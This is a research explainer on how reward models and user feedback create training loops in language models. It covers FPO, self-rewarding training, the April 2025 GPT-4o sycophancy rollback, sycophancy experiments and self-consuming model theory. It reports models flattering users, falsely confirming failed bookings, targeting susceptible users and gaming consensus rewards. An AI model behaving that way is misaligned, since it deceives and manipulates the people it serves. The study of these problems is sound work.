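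With the paper's formula and settings, and starting weights of typical size, the best answer in that direction has a true utility of about 6 out of 10, but the process overshoots it and settles at about 4. In the simulation itself, which took small steps over 300 rounds, standard training also relied more and more on the useless numbers while true utility fell.

### Foresighted policy optimisation

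The researchers' remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds the steering term back to the reward, multiplied by a coefficient γ. The exact term requires inverting a huge matrix of second derivatives. They therefore estimate only how training on an answer would change that answer's own score. If the reward model learns by minimising squared error and U is the true utility, the correction is

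−(r − U) · ‖∇r‖²,

where ‖∇r‖² measures how easily training can change the score. Suppose that this sensitivity is 0.5 and γ is 1. An answer that scores 3 but is worth only 1 gets a correction of −1, for a total of 2. An answer that scores 2.5 and is worth 2.5 gets no correction. Standard training favours the overrated answer, and FPO favours the better one.

This version requires knowing U, which the reward model is supposed to estimate. A developer who knew U for every answer could train on it directly. A second version, called lookahead, replaces the correction with the change in the answer's score between the two most recent reward models. If retraining has just lowered the score, the earlier reward model was probably overrating the answer.

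Gauthier and colleagues tested the version that has access to U in a 10-dimensional problem, using a reward model with two layers of 32 units. Over 4,000 rounds, standard training first approached the best answer and then drifted away, while FPO came close to it. The result held on average over five random seeds. The theory assumes that the reward model has a loss that curves upwards everywhere, but it did not do so at any of the 81 points they checked. Their simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the one that uses the inverted matrix, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96.

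They then trained Llama-3.2-1B for 500 steps. At each step, the policy generated eight short answers to a prompt and was trained to imitate the one with the highest reward, with or without the FPO correction. The reward model, with only its final layer trainable, learned from a comparison between the chosen answer and a reference answer, labeled by a frozen copy of the original Llama model. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

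| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO using the labelling model vs. standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO vs. standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO using the labelling model vs. lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The 63.2% result overstates what a developer could expect, because that version consulted the labelling model about all eight candidates, while standard training used it only to label the chosen answer against the reference. Lookahead did not have this advantage, and its lead is small. The researchers' one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.029, but a two-sided test would give about 0.06. Each method also had only one training run.

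The labels were also far from human preferences, since they reflected how predictable each answer was to the frozen Llama model. The researchers did not compare the policies with the original model, so the results don't show that standard training made it worse.

Foresight also depends on good raters. The effective reward is still a score from the reward model, so the steering term favours any answer that raises future scores. If the labels are accurate, good answers raise those scores. But if raters favour flattery, their judgements of flattering answers make the next reward model score flattery higher, and FPO would give those answers a bonus for causing the increase.

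### When should retraining work?

The two studies reach different conclusions partly because they set up the loop differently.

| | Four-round simulation | 10-dimensional problem | Llama experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | 7-billion-parameter gold model | True utility function | Frozen copy of the original policy |
| Reward model | Language model, retrained from the same base each round | Two layers of 32 units, updated continuously | Only the final layer changes |
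| Data used | Latest comparisons, a sample or all of them | Last 50 answers | Latest comparisons |
| Start of each round | SFT model, latest policy or a blend | Latest policy | Latest policy |
| Rounds | 4 | 4,000 | 500 |

In additional tests, Gauthier and colleagues found that enlarging the reward model in the 10-dimensional problem from 32 to 256 units per layer largely eliminated the collapse under standard training. Keeping every past answer also let standard training approach the optimum, even with the small reward model, while keeping only the last 500 did not reliably help. The small model could evidently represent the utility well enough when it had all the data, so forgetting was part of the problem. This agrees with Wolf and colleagues' finding that pooling works best.

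In the length example, the result of retraining depends on both which comparisons the reward model keeps and what shapes it can represent. If a straight-line reward model learns only from answers of 500 to 700 words, the best fit is b = −1, and the policy goes back to very short answers. New comparisons of those answers give b = 1 again, and the cycle repeats. Pooling equal amounts of both kinds of comparison gives b = 0, which ends the cycle but makes the reward model ignore length. A reward model that can represent a bend can fit all the comparisons and find the peak at 400 words.

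Retraining should therefore reduce errors when the reward model is large enough, developers keep old comparisons, and each round starts from a policy that has not collapsed. Retraining is more likely to preserve errors when a small or mostly frozen reward model learns from recent answers and the policy never restarts. Commercial reward models are far larger than the ones in these experiments, but human preferences are also far more complicated than a single peak in 10 dimensions. Nobody has measured whether retraining reduces or preserves errors in a commercial system.

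Neither study covers biases in the raters' own preferences. Such a bias returns in every round, and pooling doesn't remove it. If β = 1 and each round starts from the previous round's policy, the 0.41-point bonus for warmth in the earlier example would multiply the odds of a warm answer by 1.5 per round, and by 7.6 after five rounds. This calculation assumes that raters' preferences stay the same, although using the system may change them.

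### When the policy scores its own answers

Some methods retrain the reward model without new outside labels. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025), the reward model learns from comparisons between the updated policy's answers and the previous policy's. If such a method simply treats the newer answer as better, it will also count any bad habit the policy has just picked up as an improvement.

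Self-rewarding training goes further by using one model as both policy and scorer. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started with Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on 3,200 example answers and 1,630 examples of judging. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded them from 0 to 5. The best and worst formed a pair for DPO. The first such round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. These are the results for the fine-tuned model and the two rounds that followed:

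| | Fine-tuned | After first round | After second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

Yuan and colleagues' model became a slightly better judge without new human judgements, which counts against the idea that self-scoring must quickly go wrong. But its answers more than doubled in length, and GPT-4 judged which answers won, so some of the apparent improvement may reflect a preference for long answers that the two models share. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and found the same trend. They left open whether reward hacking occurs in their method.

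In later work, *CREAM* (2024) reports that the gains can fade after several rounds in models with about 7 billion parameters, and suggests accumulating bias in the scores as a possible cause. Its remedy, relying less on rankings that change from one version of the model to the next, can filter out noise but not a bias that stays the same across versions. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) measured how far models overrated their own outputs and found that this bias grew as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32. Choosing the highest-scoring output from a larger set also selects larger errors in the model's favour.

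A simplified case shows what happens when no outside information enters at all. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a form of self-rewarding training in which an answer's reward is its log-probability under the current model. Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal policy gives

π_next(y | x) ∝ π(y | x)^(1 + 1/β),

where ∝ means equal up to a constant factor. With β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. If a model chooses between two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40%, the more likely one rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. This is useful if the model usually favours the right answer, but it reinforces a mistake just as efficiently.

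Majority voting has the same effect, and researchers can check it on mathematics problems with known answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model solve each problem 32 times and rewarded the solutions that reached the most common answer. Accuracy on separate test problems peaked at about double the original model's. On two of three training sets, that peak matched the one from training on true answers.

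On the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the self-assigned reward rose sharply. The model had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a smaller model, which correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel, and got full reward both times because all its attempts at each question gave the same answer.

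*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on the majority answer drives the model towards whichever answer it was most likely to give at the start. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, its accuracy on that problem eventually falls to zero. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is still unsettled when training without labels works. Shafayat and colleagues could avoid the collapse by stopping training early, and they used a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop. Developers would need people's judgements to do the same for open-ended writing.

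## What happens when users' reactions become the reward?

The experiments on retraining relied on simulated raters or on the model's own judgements. A company that runs a popular chatbot can also use its customers' reactions, which they give by tapping a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart below an answer. These reactions are free and arrive every day, but they measure something different from hired raters' judgements.

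### How users differ from hired raters

A hired rater typically compares two answers to a stranger's question, following written guidelines. A user reacts to a single answer to their own question. Someone who asks about a quarrel with their sister may mark down an answer that takes the sister's side, even if a stranger would find it fair. Users also tend to react before following the advice, so the rating can't reflect how it turned out.

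The policy also has more information about a user than about a hired rater. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that the policy generally has no information about the rater who will judge its answer. It can therefore only learn what pleases raters on average. A user's earlier messages, however, may reveal what that particular person would like to hear.

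Most users never react. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of messages from the Meta AI chatbot receive a "Love" reaction, a heart emoji. Hearts are concentrated in areas such as recommendations, personal writing and bonding with the AI, and users often give them as they end a conversation.

The researchers, who work at Meta, trained a reward model to predict these hearts. The Bradley–Terry formula relies on comparisons between responses, but a heart is a reaction to a single response, so they fitted a classifier that estimates the probability of a heart instead. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the classifier's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with how often users gave hearts. The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different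 weights on the heart reward, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight of heart reward | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Rewarding the reactions of a few users made the answers more cheerful for everyone, and the version with the highest weight sometimes generated farewells turn after turn for users who had not finished. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, probably because satisfied users tend to give hearts when they are leaving rather than because of the farewell itself. Per 100,000 messages, the version with the highest weight received 28 more hearts than the baseline and used "bye" in about 2,100 more messages.

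Users did give more hearts, as the reward model had predicted, so the problem was that hearts are an imperfect measure of helpfulness.

Written complaints contain more information than a tap on a reaction button. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected real conversations in which a user objected to an answer, and had two language models revise the answer with and without the objection. According to an LLM judge, the larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the objection and 70% without it. The smaller model fixed it in 53% of cases with the objection and 26% without it. The judge agreed only weakly with a human annotator on these conversations (a kappa of 0.24). But simulated objections also helped on answers with planted errors, where agreement was much better (0.81).

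Even so, only 47.9% of the real objections applied to everyone who might ask the same question. Others were personal, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan. An LLM judge is also an imperfect substitute for users. In the real conversations where only the revision based on the objection had fixed the problem, a judge preferred that revision to the other one 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

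### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later, because the model flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company explained the failure in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

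The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. The ratings became a reward alongside the existing ones for qualities such as correctness and safety.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of its launch tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. These users were also more likely to return daily, according to four employees cited in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

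OpenAI wrote that some expert testers who tried the model by hand felt its behaviour was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report instead that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and set up an internal channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive user signals, and later called this the wrong decision.

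The A/B test was a poor check on this kind of reward because it measured whether users approved of the answers, which is close to what training had just optimised. A good result was therefore likely whether the update had made the answers better or only more flattering.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the restored version. OpenAI kept it for its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

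OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, more weight on hands-on testing, a trial phase for volunteers and better notice of small updates. It planned to weigh long-term satisfaction more heavily when using feedback, but it did not say in either post that it would stop using ratings as a reward.

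### Which causes did OpenAI establish?

OpenAI could know firsthand that the update included the new reward, that its launch tests did not measure sycophancy, and that it had released the update despite testers' doubts. It was less certain why the model had become sycophantic. In its first post, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In the second, it called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that the changes, in combination, "may have played a part".

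OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It also suspected memory, which had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad increase. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that teams at OpenAI identified the cause as too much weight on exchanges that users liked. The most direct test would be to train the same update without the user ratings, but OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

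The company's explanation is plausible even if the new reward had a fairly small weight. Imagine that the primary reward lowers the score of a flattering answer by 0.5 and the ratings raise it by 0.8. With the primary reward alone and β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(−5), or 0.007. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the total is

0.7 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × 0.8 = −0.11.

The combined reward still penalises flattery, so training multiplies its odds by 0.33. But those odds are about 50 times as high as they would be under the primary reward alone.

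### Do people prefer models that agree with them?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often chatbots side with users and how people respond. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, a total of 11,587 prompts. Some were general requests for advice, and others described harmful acts, such as forging a signature. A third set came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and included only posts where the community had judged that the poster was.

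On average, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. This appears to mean percentage points, because the figures for the three sets are 48, 51 and 47. A relative increase also can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, which were selected so that the human rate was zero. People endorsed the action in 39% of the advice requests, so the models' rate would be about 87%. These rates exclude answers that neither endorsed nor rejected the action. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 advice requests produced an answer that counted.

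The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either sided with them or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. These are the effects of endorsement in the third experiment, on seven-point scales:

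| Measure | Effect of endorsement |
|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 |
| Perceived quality of the answers | +0.46 |
| Trust in the model's competence | +0.43 |
| Trust in the model's integrity | +0.45 |
| Willingness to use the model again | +0.61 |

People trusted the agreeable model more even though it had made them less willing to apologise or change. Participants often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much.

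Because the alternative was a disapproving model, these results could mean that people dislike criticism more than they like agreement. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) offers some support for this. Its participants rated an objective chatbot lower than a baseline chatbot for respect, satisfaction and trust, but did not rate the baseline significantly differently from two deliberately sycophantic versions. If this pattern is typical, user ratings may do more to keep developers from making a model franker than to make it increasingly flattering.

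In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to feel that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice. A reward based on the majority's choice would therefore neglect a large minority who wanted something different.

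### How trust reinforces the signal

If agreeable answers get better ratings, a single round of training can make a model more agreeable, by the covariance formula discussed earlier. Users' trust in the model can then affect the ratings used in the next round.

Training on users' reactions can create a feedback loop by changing who gives the ratings. For example, a chatbot might start with equal numbers of users who like agreement and users who prefer candour. If 90% of the first group and 80% of the second keep using it after each update, people who like agreement will make up 64% of the remaining users after five updates, even though nobody has changed their mind. The ratings will then seem to show that the public wants more agreement.

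Users' beliefs can change as well. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments became more convinced that they had been right, so they might rate a later correction even lower. In a three-week study with 1,364 participants, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt increasingly understood by a chatbot. This feeling started stronger and grew faster when the chatbot was sycophantic. The chat history was reset after each conversation, so the growth came from changes in the users.

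Companies also look at whether users return. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three months after the withdrawal, that it does not measure success by time spent but does watch whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly. Returning can be a sign of usefulness, but in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, agreement also made people more willing to return.

None of these studies covers the whole cycle. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions after a single conversation and did not train a model on the ratings. The GPT-4o test reportedly measured whether users actually returned, but OpenAI withdrew the update before their reactions could shape many later versions. Public complaints are no substitute for representative data. In April 2025, ChatGPT's most vocal users objected to its flattery, but when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February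 2026, others protested because they found its successor cold. Fortune (2026) reports that by then only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used the model every day.

Ratings from real conversations suggest that users tend to miss some harms more than others. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude that users had rated. The share of thumbs-up ratings was above average in conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or important personal decisions. It was also above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on the model's words in ways that conflicted with their values, for example by sending a message it had drafted and regretting it.

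Users seem to penalise a harm once they notice it, but those who come to believe a falsehood have no reason to complain. The data don't include the same users' ratings of alternative answers, so they can't show that the harmful content itself earned the approval. Users who chose to give ratings may also differ from those who didn't.

### Can a model learn whom to manipulate?

In 2024, before the GPT-4o update, Williams and colleagues ran a simulation to test how far training on user feedback could go. They trained Llama 3 8B. The same model also played the users and supplied their ratings, except in one setting where GPT-4o mini supplied the ratings. In each round, they made the answers from the best-rated conversations more likely and those from the worst-rated ones less likely. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which works with single ratings and doesn't need paired comparisons.

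Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, agreed with extreme political views and told people that a failed booking had succeeded. The users couldn't see the booking system's error message, so they gave the false confirmation a good rating.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some of the users susceptible. These users rewarded the model for encouraging a harmful habit, while the rest rewarded it for sound advice. Background notes about each user contained hints about which group they were in. Even with 2% of users susceptible, the model learned to encourage the harmful habit in those users and gave the others appropriate advice.

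The model can learn to treat the 2% differently from the other 98%, because the formula for the ideal policy applies to each prompt separately, and here the prompt includes the notes. If the model had to treat everyone alike, the majority's preference would prevail. If a user's preferred kind of answer scores 1 and the other kind −1, sound advice for everyone averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, while giving each user what they reward averages 1. Training favours the second policy, but a developer who watches the average reward could easily overlook a gain of only 0.04.

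Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change, because the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking setting, however, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but led it to talk users out of booking instead.

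The experiment shows that such targeting is possible, but it doesn't show that it is common. The users were simulated, and the researchers had decided in advance what the susceptible ones would reward. The notes also described those users as gullible or dependent, although the result held when the researchers removed this information. Williams and colleagues cited the concurrent experiment by Wen and colleagues, which used human raters, as evidence that their findings were realistic, but the later critique of that experiment's code has weakened this evidence.

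Later work with real users offers only indirect evidence. In Meta's tests, training on heart reactions increased them most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. But Han and colleagues compared types of conversation rather than how the model treated more and less susceptible users. Sharma and colleagues found more potential for harm in conversations where users showed signs of vulnerability, but their data can't show whether training on feedback caused this or whether vulnerable people simply ask riskier questions.

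### Loops that don't change the weights

A feedback loop can also develop while a model's weights stay fixed, because its answers affect its later inputs. Within a conversation, each answer becomes part of the prompt for the next one. An answer can also affect later inputs through the outside world, as when a user sends a message the model drafted and comes back with the reply.

Sharma and colleagues describe such a loop in conversations about imagined persecution. A user mentions a suspicion and the model confirms it. The user takes this as proof and brings up further suspicions, which the model also confirms. The researchers grouped 7,200 conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs into 132 clusters, and in most clusters the distortion grew as the conversation went on. When users instead handed over moral judgements or decisions to the model, the pattern usually stayed stable. Severe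 cases of potentially distorted beliefs occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million Claude conversations in the main sample.

The two kinds of loop need different remedies. Removing a biased reward affects later training but does not stop a conversation that is already escalating. Starting a new chat clears the earlier messages from the prompt, unless the product stores them in memory. Even then, the user may still hold the belief and raise it again. Restoring an older model, as OpenAI did, changes the weights for everyone but does not change what users already believe.

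A feedback loop within a conversation can also lead to one in training. If a user gives an escalating conversation a thumbs-up and the developer trains on that rating, the model becomes more likely to give similar confirmation to other users.

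## Can the long-run course of a feedback loop be predicted?

Researchers study where a feedback loop leads by reducing it to a rule that turns one model's outputs into the next model's training data. In the basic version, a model generates several candidates, someone picks one, and developers train the next model on the picks. The rule usually leaves out the reward model, so people's preferences shape the data directly. This happens in practice when users of an image generator choose one of four pictures and the chosen pictures end up in a public dataset.

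### A trait that wins 60% of comparisons

Suppose that each output either has a certain trait or lacks it, and let p be the share that has it. Someone repeatedly picks one of two random outputs. If both have the trait, which happens with probability p², the pick has it too. If only one has it, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p), that output wins 60% of the time. If the next model reproduces the mix of picks exactly, its share is

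p′ = p² + 0.6 · 2p(1 − p) = 1.2p − 0.2p².

A trait that starts in 1% of outputs reaches 5.9% after ten rounds and 29% after twenty. It passes 50% in round 25 and approaches 100%, even though people choose the output without the trait in 40% of the comparisons where only one output has it.

Now suppose that half of each round's training data comes from a fixed source in which 1% of examples have the trait, such as text that people wrote before the loop began. Researchers call this reference data. The rule becomes

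p′ = 0.5 · 0.01 + 0.5 · (1.2p − 0.2p²),

and the share settles near 1.25%.

A trait's long-run share depends on its win rate and the amount of reference data. If the trait wins a share q of comparisons and picks make up a share η of the training data, each round multiplies a rare trait's share by about 2qη, apart from the small amount that the reference data add. The trait stays rare if 2qη is below 1 and spreads until it is common if 2qη is above 1. The table shows the share at which it settles when 1% of the reference data have it.

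| Reference data in each round | Trait wins 52.4% | Trait wins 60% | Trait wins 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.05% | 1.25% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 4.3% | 39% |
| 10% | 1.7% | 46% | 73% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For a trait that wins 60% of comparisons, cutting the reference data from 20% to 10% of the training data increases the trait's final share about tenfold, because 2qη rises from 0.96 to 1.08. The calculation also assumes that the source of the reference data stays fixed. If model outputs enter that source, as they do with text collected from the web, the trait's share of it rises above 1%.

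### Fixed preferences

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, solved a general version with any number of output types and K candidates per pick. Each output x has a fixed reward r(x), and people pick a candidate with probability proportional to exp(r(x)). For two candidates, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The next model then produces x with probability

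p′(x) = p(x) · H(x),

where H(x) is K times the average probability that x wins against K − 1 other outputs.

How fast a trait spreads depends heavily on the number of candidates, even when people's preferences are the same. For the trait that wins 60% of comparisons, H is about 1.2 with two candidates while the trait is rare, 1.33 with four and 1.5 with very many. Ten rounds therefore take the trait from 1% to 5.9% with two candidates, but to 37% with very many.

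With very many candidates, each round of picking and retraining multiplies an output's probability by exp(r(x)), up to a constant factor. This is the formula for the ideal policy with β = 1, so t rounds have the same effect as a single RLHF run with β = 1/t. Picking and retraining can therefore amplify a preference as RLHF does, even if nobody fits a reward model.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that each round without reference data raises the average of exp(r) by at least

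[(K − 1) / K] · Var(exp(r)) / exp(r_max),

where r_max is the highest reward and the variance is taken over the current model's outputs. Progress continues as long as outputs differ in reward. In the end only those with the highest reward remain, in the same proportions to one another as at the start. The proof assumes that the reward has an upper limit, that the initial model sometimes produces the best outputs, and that every new model reproduces the mix of picks exactly.

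With reference data, the average of exp(r) still rises above its starting level, but the model can't move arbitrarily far. Written in terms of η, the KL divergence from the reference data is at most

log[(1 − η) / (1 − Kη)],

provided that η is below 1/K. With two candidates and one-third picks, the limit is log 2, or 0.69. The guarantee ends when picks reach half of the data, or a quarter with four candidates. The table shows that a trait can stay rare well beyond that point.

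The experiments used artificial two-dimensional data and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. No text model was involved. In each round on CIFAR-10, an image generator produced 50,000 pictures and a formula based on a classifier selected 2,500. When the formula favoured pictures the classifier labelled as airplanes, airplanes dominated the output within ten rounds. In another experiment, the formula favoured any picture the classifier was confident about. The classes still became increasingly unequal in size, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. When two-thirds of the data were real photographs, the classes stayed roughly equal and the average reward rose before levelling off.

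### Preferences that follow the model

People may come to like what they see often, which would make the outcome hard to predict. To see why, consider a variation on the two-type example in which 60% of outputs have a trait that wins only 40% of comparisons. With fixed preferences, the trait would die out. But suppose the win rate moves part of the way towards the trait's current share after every round.

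| Win rate moves | Share at start | After 2 rounds | After 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a tenth of the way | 60% | 51% | 21% | 0% |
| half of the way | 60% | 54% | 84% | 100% |

The trait declines in both cases at first, and after two rounds the shares differ by only three percentage points. To tell the two cases apart, a developer would have to know how quickly preferences adapt.

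Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, studied a more general version. They describe each output by a list of features, φ(x), and people's preferences by a list of weights, u. The reward is the product u · φ(x), and after each round the weights move towards the average features of the new model's outputs:

u′ = (1 − α)u + α · E[φ(x)].

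Here α is the speed at which preferences adapt. People choose among K candidates as before, and the number τ sets how strongly differences in reward affect their choices.

Without reference data, the model can end up producing only one type of output, with people's preferences matching that type's features. Any type can be the one that remains, depending on where the system starts. The proof that the system moves toward such a state covers only starting points near it. If different types have no features in common, the proof applies only when one type already makes up more than 87.5% of outputs. An item with a slight advantage in reward doesn't always come to dominate, although Wei and colleagues also write that it does. In the second row of the table, outputs without the trait win 60% of comparisons at first and still disappear.

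With enough reference data, there is a single end state, and the system reaches it from any starting point. The proof requires

η · (L₁ + 2L₂) < 1, with L₁ = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) and L₂ = 2τe^(4τ).

This condition is extremely strict. If an output with a reward one point higher wins 60% of comparisons, picks may make up at most 3.7% of the training data. At the τ of 5 used in the experiments, the limit is about one example in ten billion. Yet the experiments were stable when picks made up 10% of the data, so the proof shows that a safe amount exists but gives little idea of how large it is.

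The main experiments again used CIFAR-10. Without reference data, airplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% of pictures in 20 rounds if the simulated users initially preferred airplanes, and cats came to dominate if they initially preferred cats. With 90% real photographs, the classes stayed nearly equal from both starting points. With α at 0.01, the starting preferences still had a weight of 82% after 20 rounds, so these runs mostly tested a loop with nearly fixed preferences. When the researchers raised α to 0.3, airplanes came to dominate more slowly because preferences first moved towards the model's even mix of classes.

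Wei and colleagues also trained GPT-2 small, a text model with 124 million parameters, on short news items covering four topics. When the simulated users preferred sports and there was no reference data, sports made up more than 90% of outputs by the tenth round. But the model didn't learn as the theory assumes. Even when it trained only on real news split equally among the topics, its outputs favored some topics over others, and the shares fluctuated from round to round.

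Developers can also choose reference data to steer the loop towards a particular mix. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four image classes to make up at least 8% of outputs, so their algorithm filled about 97% of the reference data with those classes. Each ended at 8.4% or more, even though two-thirds of the training data were picks. With an even mix of classes in the reference data, all four ended below 8% when half of the training data were picks. With GPT-2, a topic that was supposed to make up 15% of outputs reached only 14%, even after the researchers corrected for the model's imperfect learning. The method also requires developers to know in advance what they want to preserve.

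Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, looked at beliefs instead of tastes. In their model, an AI adviser learns from its users' beliefs and the users learn from the adviser, but each treats the other as an independent source. They therefore count the same evidence again and again. If there are n users, the adviser gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁ and the users give the adviser's belief a weight of λ₂, the group settles on a false belief when

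n · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1.

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. But nobody has measured these weights for a real chatbot, and people may give each opinion less weight in a larger group, as the researchers acknowledge.

Qiu and colleagues also examined real conversations with GPT models. The variety of concepts in users' messages fell suddenly after some new versions were released and stayed lower, as the hypothesis predicts. In other cases variety increased over time. A new release can also change who uses a chatbot and for what, so the declines are only suggestive evidence that users' beliefs had converged.

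### Several models at once

Models also train on one another's outputs. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that each learn from real data, their own outputs and the other model's outputs. People pick some of the outputs. The paper proves that the pair settles into a single stable state if both models use enough real data. The proof assumes that each model's loss function has a simple bowl shape, which neural networks' loss functions generally don't.

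More picks bring a single model's outputs closer to people's preferences, but they can have the opposite effect when two models learn from each other. For example, suppose users of model A want warmth, and their picks make it 1 unit warmer but also 1 unit less detailed. Model B learns from A and becomes 1.5 units less warm for every unit of detail missing from its training data. When A then learns from B, its net change in warmth is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Zhang and colleagues' numerical example also gives −0.5, but with their numbers, repeated retraining would drive the models away from the stable state.

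Their experiment with image generators supports the idea more directly. One model's users preferred warm colours and the other's preferred cool ones. In each round, the researchers added 2,000 picks to the first model's training data, which raised the share of picks from 50% to 60%. The extra picks increased that model's reward when at most 30% of its model-generated data came from the other model, and reduced it when the share was larger. They also lowered the share of real data from 50% to 40%, which may also have affected the reward.

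Another experiment used two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a text model with half a billion parameters. One was supposed to summarise long articles and the other to paraphrase short texts, but each trained only on the other's kind of text. Their rewards rose on the text they trained on and hardly changed on their own tasks. A developer who tested each model only on its own task would have missed the increase.

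*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) extends the mathematics to any number of models but leaves out people's choices. A small disturbance dies out if the models and the connections between them don't amplify it overall. Exchanging outputs also makes the models more alike. The tests used artificial data and CIFAR-10.

### An owner and a public

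The company that trains a model and the people who use it may want different things. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the owner picks outputs and trains the next model on them. The public then picks some of the new model's outputs, for example by sharing them, and these are added to the dataset for the next round. In this loop, both sides have fixed preferences, each model reproduces its training data exactly, and the original data eventually become a negligible share of the dataset.

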